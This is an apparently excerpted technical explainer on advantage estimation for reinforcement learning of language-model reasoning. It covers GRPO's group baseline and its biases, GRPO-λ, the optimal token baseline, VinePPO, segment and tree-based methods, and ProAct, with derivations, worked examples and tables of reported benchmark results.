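- It leaves out the 20% where they disagree most when rewarding the policy for keeping its choices varied. A separate test of this change showed a gain of about 7 points.

Ignoring advantages also means that the expected update is no longer the full policy gradient, even if both critics are exact. AsyPPO still requires sampling a group of responses for each prompt. The team tried 16 to 128 responses per prompt and recommends 32.

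## How GRPO replaces the value model with a group mean

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024, about a year before DeepSeek-R1 made it popular. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) drops the critic because it takes memory and computation, and because it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last.

*DeepSeekMath* adds that comparing responses suits its reward model, because developers typically train such models on comparisons between responses to the same question. DeepSeek-R1 later used GRPO with rule-based rewards for mathematics, coding and logic problems.

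### One advantage for the whole response

For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ responses with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward $\bar R$ and divides by its standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets this same advantage, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective.

Suppose one response in a group of eight is correct. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct response gets an advantage of $0.875/0.331 = 2.65$ and each wrong one gets $-0.125/0.331 = -0.38$. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are 0.875 and −0.125. The eight advantages add up to zero in both cases.

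*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO to a 7-billion-parameter model with about 144,000 questions, 64 responses per question and at most 1,024 tokens per response. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH and from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16 responses to each of 32 questions per update and allowed up to 32,768 tokens per response, later 65,536.

In a smaller experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO with a method that gives every correct response a weight of 1 and ignores the wrong ones, which is equivalent to REINFORCE without a baseline. GRPO did better on both benchmarks, but it also used the reward model's graded scores, so the baseline may not explain the whole difference. The comparison did not include PPO, so it does not show whether dropping the critic hurt performance.

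### Sources of bias in the original formula

The group mean includes the response's own reward, which breaks the baseline rule. Let $b_i$ be the average reward of the other $G-1$ responses. Then $\bar R = \big(R_i + (G-1)\,b_i\big)/G$, and

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i - b_i).$$

In the group of eight, the leave-one-out advantages are 1 for the correct response and $-1/7$ for each wrong one. Multiplying them by 7/8 gives 0.875 and −0.125, as before. The expected gradient is therefore 7/8 of the true one, in the same direction. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses $b_i$ and doesn't have this bias. *Le Critique* gives the same identity and describes the bias as harmless. A slightly higher learning rate cancels it, as long as every prompt has the same group size.

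Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves it out because, as Qi and colleagues explain, it can reweight prompts according to how much their rewards vary. With 0/1 rewards, we can calculate by how much. Let $p$ be the prompt's true success rate and $q$ the share of correct responses in a particular group. Correct responses get an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and wrong ones get $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average summed scores of correct and wrong responses, the group's average contribution to the gradient is

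$$q\sqrt{\tfrac{1-q}{q}}\;\mu_+ - (1-q)\sqrt{\tfrac{q}{1-q}}\;\mu_- = \sqrt{q(1-q)}\,(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The true gradient for the prompt is $\nabla p = p\,\mu_+$, and since scores average to zero, $p\,\mu_+ + (1-p)\,\mu_- = 0$. It follows that $\mu_+ - \mu_- = \nabla p / \big(p(1-p)\big)$. On average, then, the division multiplies the prompt's gradient by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\big]}{p(1-p)}.$$

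| Success rate of the prompt | Multiplier, groups of 8 | Multiplier, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.86 | 2.00 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 2.61 | 10.05 |

It is correct to object that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts the policy rarely solves, but the practical importance of this depends on the group size. In very large groups, a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time counts five times as much as one it solves half the time. In groups of eight, it counts only 1.4 times as much, because most groups for the harder prompt contain no correct response and contribute nothing.

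There is a reasonable case for keeping the division by the group's standard deviation. It changes how much each prompt counts, but not the direction of any single prompt's expected gradient. In large groups, the result is the gradient of the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ instead of the average of $p$, where $p$ is a prompt's success rate. Both averages rise with every prompt's success rate, so both are highest when the policy solves everything. A developer who cares most about problems that the policy rarely solves may prefer the extra weight the division gives them. The division also makes updates independent of the scale of the rewards, which is useful with a reward model, whose scores have no natural unit.

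Rewards of 0 or 1 already have a fixed scale, so it is harder to justify the extra weight that dividing by the group's standard deviation puts on very easy prompts. If 15 of 16 responses are correct, the incorrect one gets an advantage of −3.87 with the division and −0.94 without it. Qi and colleagues stopped normalizing critic-based advantages for much the same reason.

The original objective has another bias because it averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. A token in a 4,000-token response has a quarter of the weight of one in a 1,000-token response. For a response of $T$ tokens and a fixed baseline $b$, the update follows the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)/T]$, not of $\mathbb{E}[R]$. This favours short responses among the correct ones and long responses among the wrong ones. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a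 bias towards shorter responses, which is true only of the correct ones. Dr. GRPO avoids the bias by dividing by the maximum length, which is the same for every response.

### Groups with identical rewards

If all responses in a group are wrong, or all are correct, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no gradient, except from any penalty for drifting from the reference model. If each of the $G$ responses is independently correct with probability $p$, the group is entirely wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$ and entirely correct with probability $p^G$.

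| Success rate of the prompt | Identical rewards, G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.003% | effectively 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

With 16 responses per group and a success rate of 0.05, 44% of groups contain only failures. Groups with only successes also become more common as training brings more prompts close to a success rate of 1. Fewer groups then contribute to each update, which makes the update noisier.

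DAPO discards groups with identical rewards and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Parthasarathi and colleagues describe this resampling as a way to keep gradients meaningful. If every prompt had a success rate of 0.05, DAPO would have to generate about 1.8 groups of 16 responses for each group it kept.

Discarding these groups leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged. They would have added zero, so leaving them out of the average only makes the expected gradient larger, by the same factor for every prompt. The benefit is that each update uses the same number of informative groups throughout training. However, this doesn't extract more information from each response, and generating a larger batch would reduce the noise just as much.

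If the code instead kept sampling the *same* prompt until its group had mixed rewards, each prompt's gradient would be divided by its own chance of producing a mixed group. With 16 responses and a success rate of 0.01, that chance is 15%, so the prompt would count almost seven times as much as it should.

### What a larger group buys

The leave-one-out mean is a noisy estimate of the prompt's value. Write $\sigma^2$ for the variance of the reward, which is $p(1-p)$ for 0/1 rewards. The average of $G-1$ independent rewards has a variance of $\sigma^2/(G-1)$, and it is independent of the response being scored, so the two variances add:

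$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i - b_i)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\sigma^2.$$

The mean squared weight would be $\sigma^2$ if the baseline were the prompt's exact value. Using the group estimate instead doubles it with two responses and raises it by 33% with four, 14% with eight, 7% with 16 and 2% with 64. The variance of the gradient grows by about the same proportion when the noise in a single response is much larger than the true gradient, as it usually is.

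This also shows that groups with identical rewards waste less than their number suggests. At a success rate of 0.05 and 16 responses per prompt, 44% of the groups contribute nothing, but knowing the exact success rate would reduce the mean squared weight by only about 6%. An exact baseline would give each response in an all-wrong group a weight of just −0.05, and those responses contain little information about how to succeed, whatever the baseline.

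Larger groups also have a cost when the total number of responses is fixed, because the batch then covers fewer prompts. Let $D$ be the variance of the true gradient from one prompt to another, and $N$ the noise from one response when the baseline is exact. With $B$ responses in total, the variance of the batch gradient is roughly

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(G\,D + \frac{G}{G-1}\,N\right).$$

The first term grows with the group size and the second shrinks towards $N$, so their sum is smallest at $G = 1 + \sqrt{N/D}$. For example, if the noise from one response is 49 times the variance between prompts, the best group size is eight. Larger groups may make sense on very hard prompts if the trainer discards unsuccessful groups or divides by the standard deviation, but improving the baseline isn't a good reason to use groups much larger than eight or 16.

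### The wrong baseline for later tokens

Even with an infinitely large group, the baseline is the value of the prompt, and GRPO uses it for every later prefix too. In the two-route problem, suppose five responses in a group pick route A and three pick route B. Four of the responses on route A succeed and the other four responses in the group fail, so the mean reward is 0.5.

| Responses | Reward | GRPO advantage, without the division | True advantage of the first step |
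|---|---|---|---|
| Four on route A | 1 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| One on route A | 0 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Three on route B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 |

GRPO penalizes the good first step of the failed response on route A, as PPO does at λ = 1, but the successful responses on that route correct for this. The five responses on route A give it a total weight of $4 \times 0.5 - 0.5 = +1.5$, and the three on route B give it a total weight of −1.5. Over many groups, GRPO without the division estimates the first step's gradient correctly, apart from the factor of $(G-1)/G$.

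The cost is in the variance. At a later prefix $s$, the mean squared weight is

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(R \mid s)}_{\text{unavoidable}} + \underbrace{\big(V(s) - V(x)\big)^2}_{\text{wrong prefix}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{G-1}}_{\text{finite group}}.$$

After route A, with groups of eight, these terms are 0.09, 0.16 and 0.036, and they sum to 0.286. An infinite group would remove only the last term, while using the exact value of the prefix as the baseline would remove the last two. The second term is much smaller when single steps matter less, as in the earlier example with easy and hard prompts.

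### GRPO-λ: is the mismatch a bias?

The group mean estimates the value of the prompt, so it is certainly a poor estimate of a later prefix's value. Parthasarathi and colleagues argue that this makes it a biased estimate at every later token, and that GRPO should therefore use something like GAE. But GRPO uses the group mean only as a baseline, and a prompt-level baseline leaves the expected gradient unbiased at every token of the response.

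They also claim in a lemma that the mismatch, $V(x) - V(s_t)$, can't exceed the probability that the policy would have ended its response before step $t$. The two-route problem is a counterexample. After route B, the value has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, a difference of 0.4, but the lemma's upper limit is zero because no response ends after its first step.

The proof splits the prompt's value into the expected reward that arrives before step $t$ and the expected reward that arrives later, then wrongly equates the later part with the value of the particular prefix $s_t$. The later part is an average over all the prefixes that the policy might have reached, which in this example is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$. The inequality holds for that average but not for individual prefixes. Adding the limit to the advantages as a correction didn't help, and the method does not include it.

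GRPO-λ itself starts from a correct identity. By regrouping the terms of GAE, we can write the gradient estimate as

$$\sum_t \hat A_t\, z_t = \sum_t \delta_t\,\big(z_t + \lambda z_{t-1} + \lambda^2 z_{t-2} + \dots\big).$$

The sum in brackets is called an *eligibility trace*. It passes each one-step error $\delta_t$ back to earlier tokens, with less weight the further back they are. GRPO has no critic and hence no one-step errors, so Parthasarathi and colleagues put the response's whole advantage $\hat A$ in place of every $\delta_t$. This changes what the formula does. At the first gradient step on a batch, a token with $n$ tokens after it now has the weight

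$$\hat A\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^n) = \hat A\;\frac{1 - \lambda^{n+1}}{1-\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.99, the last token's weight is $\hat A$, a token 100 places before the end has 64 times that weight, and one far from the end has nearly 100 times. All the weights in a response still have the same sign, so a good first step in a failed response gets a larger penalty than a mistake near the end. The traces reduce the relative influence of the last few hundred tokens, but they don't identify which tokens helped. Unlike the prompt-level baseline, they also bias the gradient, because they scale the contributions of early and late tokens by different amounts.

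The comparison of the two methods used models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and groups of eight responses. Each score is an average over five mathematics benchmarks and several training sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 33.4 | 34.6 | 1.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 33.5 | 36.3 | 2.8 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-3B | 14.2 | 20.0 | 5.8 |
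| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.9 | 45.1 | 2.2 |

The gain was 4.5 points with the 7B model's best training set, but all eight variants of GRPO-λ scored below plain GRPO when R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was trained on GSM8K.

Another change may explain some of the gains. To keep training stable, any advantage below −0.1 was raised to −0.1, a setting listed only for GRPO-λ. In a group of eight with one correct response, this changes each wrong response's advantage from −0.38 to −0.1 and leaves the correct one's at 2.65, so training mostly reinforces correct responses. The larger token weights may also have made the updates bigger. A fair test of the traces would use the same limit for plain GRPO and tune its learning rate separately.

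The experiments also provide little evidence about long reasoning. The maximum response length was 256 tokens for the three smaller models and 768 for the largest, much less than models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 normally write. At λ = 0.99, the change in weight is spread over most of a 256-token response, but it would affect only the last few percent of a 10,000-token response.

### The optimal token baseline

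Li and colleagues, whose work on training collapse appeared in the first section, kept the group but weighted each response's reward by its accumulated squared score length. Their optimal token baseline (OTB) therefore differs from one position to the next:

$$\hat B_t = \frac{\sum_i W_t^{(i)} R_i}{\sum_i W_t^{(i)}}.$$

Here $W_t^{(i)}$ is the total for response $i$'s first $t$ tokens, and only responses still running at position $t$ count. The baseline is closest to the rewards of responses with many improbable tokens.

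Suppose the policy in the two-route problem picks route A nine times in ten. With a large group, the baseline at the first token is the 0.18 calculated in the first section. Once later tokens have added 1 to each response's weight, the baseline is 0.72. Once they have added 10, it is 0.81, close to the prompt's value of 0.82. So OTB corrects the baseline at the lopsided decision and then returns to roughly the group mean.

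The OTB baseline depends on the prompt and the position, but not on the content of a particular response. Two responses with the same reward get the same advantage at the same position, even if one is on route A and the other on route B. OTB therefore cannot remove most of the "wrong prefix" term from the variance. Unlike a single group mean, it can reflect that responses still running after many tokens may be less likely to succeed.

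The name also promises more than the derivation provides. Li and colleagues minimize $\mathbb{E}[W_t (R - B_t)^2]$ separately at each position and describe the result as the exact solution to the variance problem. But the full variance also depends on how the scores of different tokens combine. Among baselines that depend only on prompt and position, setting its derivative to zero gives

$$B_t = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\; z_t \cdot \sum_j z_j\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|z_t\|^2\big]},$$

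which is generally a different number. If the scores at different positions are perpendicular, for instance, only the current token's squared score matters and the accumulated weights are not optimal. Li and colleagues did test a version that used only the current token, and the accumulated weights gave more stable training and higher scores. Accumulation may help for a practical reason: most tokens are nearly certain, so single-token weights in a small group could leave one response determining the whole baseline.

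The experiments used two models trained on mathematics problems, with groups of 16 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. One model answered directly, and the other could write and run Python code over up to five turns. The comparison includes RLOO and two baselines that use a single weighted average of rewards for the whole response. OPO weights the rewards by response length, and the other baseline weights them by each response's total squared score length. SimpleTIR, which filters out invalid attempts, was tested only with Python.

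| Setting and method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answers (Qwen3-8B-Base): GRPO | 25.3 | 31.4 | 80.9 | 90.5 |
| RLOO | 24.4 | 29.0 | 74.5 | 90.6 |
| OPO | 27.3 | 35.3 | 84.5 | 93.3 |
| Total score length | 30.1 | 33.1 | 80.6 | 90.8 |
| OTB | 30.3 | 37.3 | 85.1 | 93.4 |
| With Python (Qwen2.5-7B): GRPO | 18.5 | 27.6 | 59.5 | 76.9 |
| RLOO | 20.1 | 25.0 | 62.4 | 76.1 |
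| OPO | 20.8 | 29.9 | 64.8 | 76.9 |
| Total score length | 21.2 | 30.6 | 62.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleTIR | 26.7 | 37.9 | 71.3 | 82.3 |
| OTB | 28.1 | 41.5 | 79.5 | 84.7 |

OTB had the highest score in every column, and its gains over GRPO were much larger when the model could use Python. For direct answers, its lead over the best alternative was at most two points. Each figure is the highest score a method reached at any time during training, which is generous to all of them. Comparing GRPO with RLOO gives an idea of the uncertainty. Their advantages differ only by a constant factor and the division by the standard deviation, yet on AMC 2023 GRPO was six points ahead in one setting and three behind in the other.

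The evidence on stability is stronger than the evidence on peak scores. Training with OTB stayed stable when the maximum response length was doubled to about 16,000 tokens or when the model was allowed ten turns with Python. Training collapsed early when response length was used as the weight, in either the token-level or the whole-response baseline. The whole-response baseline with squared score lengths lasted longer before collapsing.

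Some of this stability may come from an effect of including a response's own reward. If $w_i$ is response $i$'s share of the total weight at a position and $b_i$ is the weighted average reward of the others, then

$$R_i - \hat B_t = (1 - w_i)\,(R_i - b_i).$$

In ordinary GRPO this factor is the same for every token, so it only changes the size of the update. Here it varies with the response and the position, and it depends on the token just sampled, because a rare token increases $w_i$. That biases the gradient's direction. Li and colleagues call the bias negligible and compare it to GRPO's, but with four responses the average reduction is a quarter.

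The effect is largest at the end of the longest response. Once the others have finished, $w_i$ is 1, the baseline equals the response's own reward, and its remaining tokens get no gradient. If several failed responses run to the length limit after all the successful ones have ended, their remaining tokens also get an advantage of zero, whereas GRPO would penalize them all. This could prevent many noisy updates, but it also means the policy learns nothing from the last part of the longest attempt in each group, even if that part contains the correct answer. Testing a leave-one-out version of OTB would show how much of the stability comes from the weights themselves.

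## Estimating a prefix's value by sampling continuations

Researchers can check a critic's predictions by having the policy finish a response several times from the same prefix and averaging the rewards. This average can also replace the critic during training.

Sampling several continuations from an intermediate state requires returning to that state, which most reinforcement-learning environments don't allow. A robot can't be returned to the exact state it was in ten seconds ago, and even Gym, a standard toolkit for simulated tasks, resets an environment only to its starting state. With text, the state is the prefix itself, so the training code can feed any prefix back to the model and sample a new ending. Chess and Go programs can also return to a position, which lets them play it out many times.

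### How VinePPO works

Kazemnejad and colleagues built VinePPO on this idea. They took the name from the "vine" variant of an earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization, which also sampled several continuations from intermediate states. VinePPO keeps the rest of PPO and changes only the advantages:

1. The policy writes a response, and the code splits it into reasoning steps. For GSM8K each line is a step. For MATH the code splits at line breaks and punctuation outside formulas, and breaks up steps of more than 100 characters at equals signs where it can.
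2. From the prefix at the start of each step, the policy samples $K$ continuations, and the checker scores them. Their average reward is the Monte Carlo value estimate $\hat V$.
3. Every token in a step gets the same advantage, which is the estimate after the step minus the estimate before it. For the last step, the response's actual reward takes the place of the later estimate.
4. PPO updates the policy on the original responses. It doesn't train on the continuations, since nobody has worked out which of *their* steps deserve credit.

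GRPO's group mean is the same kind of estimate, made for the prompt alone.

In one example, the problem gives $f(x) = 2x-3$ and $g(f(x)) = 5-4x$ and asks for $g(4)$. The model sets out to compute $f(4)$ when it should solve $f(x) = 4$. That step gets an advantage of −0.6, and the steps after it get zero.

### Why the gradient is unbiased for any K

VinePPO's advantages have the same form as PPO's at λ = 0, the setting where a poor critic does the most harm. Sampled values avoid that harm because they contain only random sampling error.

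Take a token $y_t$ in a step that runs from prefix $s_a$ to prefix $s_b$. Its weight is $\hat V(s_b) - \hat V(s_a)$. The second estimate depends only on text written before the token and on separate continuations, so it is a valid baseline and contributes nothing on average. The first estimate equals $V(s_b)$ on average, whatever the number of continuations. Averaging $V(s_b)$ over the ways the policy might have finished the step after $y_t$ gives $V(s_{t+1})$. Therefore

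$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(s_b) - \hat V(s_a))\,z_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\,z_t\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t, y_t)\,z_t\big].$$

$K$ doesn't appear in the result, so even one continuation per prefix gives the correct gradient on average. The argument assumes that the end of a step depends only on the text so far. The rule for splitting long steps slightly violates this assumption, because whether an equals sign counts as a boundary depends on how much text follows it.

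Using more continuations reduces the variance of the estimate. In the two-route problem, the variance with $K$ continuations is $0.09/K$ for the prefix after route A and $0.25/K$ for the prompt. The advantage of picking A is +0.4, and the standard error of its estimate is $\sqrt{0.34/K}$. This is 0.58 at $K=1$, which is larger than the advantage itself, and 0.19 at $K=9$.

The table compares these estimates with GRPO's weights, computed here with a leave-one-out baseline and without dividing by the standard deviation. Each entry is the mean squared error relative to the true advantage. The last column covers the steps between the choice of route and the final answer, where the true advantage is zero.

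| Method | Picking route A | A later step on route A |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 0.126 | 0.286 |
| VinePPO, K = 1 | 0.340 | 0.180 |
| VinePPO, K = 3 | 0.113 | 0.060 |
| VinePPO, K = 9 | 0.038 | 0.020 |

With three or more continuations, VinePPO has a smaller error at the later steps than a perfect baseline would give, because it averages several outcomes. A baseline still leaves the randomness of a single outcome, which is 0.09 on route A.

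An unlucky estimate of a prefix's value affects two steps, the one that ends at that prefix and the one that starts there. In another of the printed examples, the model adds two fractions correctly, yet one line gets −0.3 and the next gets +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues say that neither line is meaningfully wrong or insightful. If they used nine continuations, chance is a plausible explanation. A prefix with a true value of 0.9 gets six or fewer successes out of nine about 5% of the time, which would make the step before it look bad and the step after it look good.

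### What VinePPO achieved

The 2024 experiments cover two models, RhoMath 1.1B and DeepSeekMath 7B, each trained separately on MATH and GSM8K with $K=9$. The team tuned PPO's settings through an extensive search and reused them for VinePPO without further tuning.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and RLOO with both models on both datasets, and its lead was larger on MATH, the harder of the two. It also had higher test accuracy than the other methods at the same training accuracy, which matters if good training problems are scarce. It drifted less from the starting model at a given accuracy. Kazemnejad and colleagues attribute the smaller drift to the many steps with an advantage of exactly zero, which VinePPO leaves out of the loss.

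| Model, trained on MATH | Time per update, PPO | Time per update, VinePPO | Fewer updates to reach PPO's peak | Less time to reach PPO's peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B | 80 s | 380 s | 9 times | 3.0 times |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 312 s | 583 s | 2.8 times | 1.51 times |

The figures for the larger model are consistent, since 2.8 times fewer updates, each taking 1.87 times as long, would cut total time by a factor of 1.5. For the smaller model, the same calculation gives 1.9 rather than 3.0. The update times are averages, and the discrepancy may arise because the early updates, which were enough for VinePPO to catch up, ran faster than the later ones.

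In an ablation with RhoMath 1.1B, accuracy rose as $K$ went from 1 to 3 to 9. Training with more continuations was also faster overall, because the better updates outweighed the slower sampling. Small values of $K$ still worked well. This may be because most steps aren't decisive, and the table of errors shows that one continuation has a larger error than GRPO's weight at the decisive step but a smaller error at every other step on the route.

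The comparison with GRPO and RLOO favors VinePPO more than it appears to. Every method trained on 64 responses per question, not counting VinePPO's continuations. A MATH solution has about eight steps, so VinePPO sampled about 70 continuations for each response it trained on. GRPO might have closed part of the gap with the same amount of sampling, but the published timings compare VinePPO only with PPO. The team also started GRPO and RLOO from PPO's settings and tuned only the drift penalty.

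### The cost for long responses

Responses in these experiments had at most 1,024 tokens. Reasoning models now write responses many times longer, so sampling continuations takes more compute.

Suppose a response has $T$ tokens and we estimate the value at $m$ evenly spaced prefixes, starting with the prompt. If the continuations run to the original length, they need

$$K\,T\;\frac{m+1}{2}$$

extra tokens. For a response of 8,000 tokens, ten prefixes and $K=9$, that is 396,000 tokens, or roughly 50 times the response itself. With 512 responses per update, the total is about 200 million tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues reached at best 30,000 tokens per second on eight H100 processors. At that speed the continuations for a single update would take nearly two hours.

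Ten prefixes also divide the response coarsely, into steps of 800 tokens. If steps stay at 100 tokens, the number of prefixes grows with the response's length, and the number of extra tokens grows with the square of that length. The same 8,000-token response then needs 2.9 million extra tokens.

A developer could instead use 50 times the sampling to generate about 50 times as many GRPO responses, which would cut the variance of the batch gradient by a factor of about 50. In the two-route problem, nine continuations reduce the squared error by a factor of three at the first step and 14 at later ones. By this measure, generating more responses is the better use of the tokens, although the developer would also have to train on all of them, which takes a lot of compute too. Li and colleagues, who used continuations to measure value flattening, also point out that this kind of credit assignment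 requires a lot of compute as responses lengthen.

### Choosing where to estimate

Skipping prefixes where the value can't have changed much reduces computation. If the policy assigned probability $p$ to a token, the value before it is $p$ times the value after that token plus $1-p$ times the average value after the alternatives. The token's advantage is therefore $1-p$ times the difference between those two values. With 0/1 rewards, its magnitude can't exceed $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.99 changes the chance of success by at most one percentage point.

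In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) call a token a cutpoint if the policy gave it a probability below 0.9, and they end a segment after every fifth cutpoint. Their method, SPO-chain, then works like VinePPO, sampling nine continuations from each segment boundary. The boundaries depend only on the text so far, so they add no bias.

When RhoMath 1.1B was trained on GSM8K with most of VinePPO's settings, SPO-chain scored higher than VinePPO's published result and took less time to generate its samples. Ending a segment after every second cutpoint worked slightly better, and ending one after every hundredth worked much worse. Dividing the text at cutpoints also worked better than dividing it at line breaks or into segments of equal length, even though it used the fewest continuations. With DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, SPO-chain roughly matched VinePPO with far fewer segment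 boundaries.

SPO-chain also applies a *probability mask*, which means that only the cutpoints receive the segment's advantage and the other tokens drop out of the policy loss. The team tested the mask on GRPO as well:

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | All tokens | Cutpoints only |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.7 | 53.6 |
| SPO-chain | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The mask gives GRPO most of SPO-chain's improvement over plain GRPO without sampling any continuations. Sampled values add 9.3 points without the mask but only 3.1 with it. The 3.1-point gain is the better measure of whether continuations are worth their extra compute, since the mask can be used without them.

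The mask does bias the gradient, though. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens at some prefix, with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and the mask drops the common token and keeps the rare one. With exact advantages, the expected gradient is still 95% of the true one. The bias can be larger with GRPO's weights. After route A, the average weight is +0.4 for every token, because the prefix is better than the prompt. Normally the updates from the common and the rare token cancel. With the common one masked, training makes the rare token more probable even if it is no better. After route B, training makes the rare token less probable even if it is no worse. Guo and colleagues suggest that the mask reduces overfitting, which they had observed in GRPO as a steady fall in the number of distinct responses. Extra probability for rare tokens on promising routes might be part of that effect, but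 they did not test this.

### Sharing continuations in a tree

VinePPO discards its continuations after using their rewards to estimate values, but sampling in a tree lets the continuations also serve as training data. For long reasoning, Guo and colleagues propose SPO-tree, in which the policy writes six different first segments for a prompt, continues each of them in six ways, and finishes each of those in six ways, producing 216 complete responses. A segment's estimated value is the average reward of all the responses that include it. Its advantage is this estimate minus the average for its siblings, the segments that start from the same prefix.

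This amounts to repeating GRPO's comparison at every fork. It has the same small flaw that the average includes the segment's own estimate, which shrinks the gradient to 5/6 of its size. Early prefixes get the most accurate estimates because 36 responses pass through each first segment and only six through each second one.

The tree saves tokens only where responses share text, which is near the start. In the long-reasoning runs, the first two segments had 600 tokens each, and the third ran to the end of the response. For 2,000-token responses, the tree needs 198,000 tokens, while 216 separate responses would need 432,000. For 8,000-token responses, the saving is only 14%. The last 6,800 tokens of each response would also share a single advantage, so most of the trace would get no finer credit than GRPO gives.

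Training on 216 responses to one question in a single update risks overfitting to that question, so the team spread them over eight updates and mixed them with responses to other questions. This makes the later responses somewhat stale, because the policy has changed by the time it trains on them, and PPO's clipping only partly corrects for this.

Guo and colleagues compared SPO-tree with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on MATH with a context of 2,000 tokens and then 4,000. Accuracy on MATH-500, in percent, depended heavily on the context they allowed in the test:

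| Context in the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO-tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

SPO-tree's lead over GRPO shrinks from 11.6 points to 0.8 as the context limit rises. The model seems to have learned more about reaching answers in fewer tokens than about solving new problems. Guo and colleagues also attribute the lead to better token efficiency. But SPO-tree used the probability mask in this comparison and GRPO did not, and on GSM8K the mask alone raised GRPO's score by almost eight points. This makes it hard to tell how much of the gain at short contexts comes from the tree.

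Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, grow the tree from finished responses instead. They sample six responses to a prompt, pick the two tokens in each where the policy's uncertainty was highest, excluding those near the end, and sample two new endings from just before each token. This gives 30 responses. An ending that starts at a random point is half a response long on average, so the whole tree takes about as many tokens to generate as 18 separate responses. Hou and colleagues compared this method with ordinary sampling of 16 responses per prompt, with up to 8,192 tokens each, using the average score on six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

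| Model | Before training | Separate responses | TreeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 24.7 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36.0 | 41.6 | 44.5 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 63.6 | 64.5 | 65.8 |

More training data may account for this improvement, since TreeRL trained on 480 responses per update and the ordinary runs on 256. When trained on only 16 responses from each tree, the 14B model's average fell by 3.2 points, which eliminated its lead. The intermediate values seem to matter less. Using only the difference from the overall success rate, without the difference from the preceding step, lowered the score by 1.3 points. Sampling a tree also takes about twice as long as sampling separate responses, because the second round of endings can't begin until the first has finished.

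TreeRL's estimates are also biased, because it picks the forks after seeing the whole response. Suppose the policy's first token is right 95% of the time and then guarantees success, while a wrong first token guarantees failure. The wrong token is the surprising one, so if the policy generates it, the fork goes just before it and the new endings succeed 95% of the time. If the first token is right, the fork falls somewhere later and the new endings always succeed. Overall, the new endings succeed 99.75% of the time, although the prompt's value is 0.95. Forking at surprising tokens resamples the policy's unusual mistakes, so the success rates in the tree are too high. In other problems, the surprising token may be a lucky insight, and resampling it makes the success rates too low.

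The weighting also overcounts text that responses share. Text before the first fork appears in all five responses of its tree. TreeRL divides its weight by $\sqrt 5$, so it still counts 2.2 times as much as if it were used once. Hou and colleagues chose this rule because it scored 1.9 points higher than no division.

*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later applied tree search to LLM agents, and *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) used it to improve policy-gradient learning from a limited number of samples.

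### Letting a cheaper policy finish

Continuations take so much compute because the model being trained has to generate them. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead generate them with a policy that picks moves at random. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to play two games through text: 2048, in which the player merges numbered tiles on a grid, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model takes three to six seconds to think through one move, while random play can finish more than 1,000 games of 2048 from a given position in under three seconds.

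Either algorithm can use the averages over random play. In the GRPO version, the model proposes several moves from the same position, and the code compares them by their immediate reward plus the average result of random play afterwards. If the model proposes the same move every time, the code compares it with the average over all possible moves, so the group still contributes to the update. The PPO version blends the random-play estimate with a learned critic's prediction.

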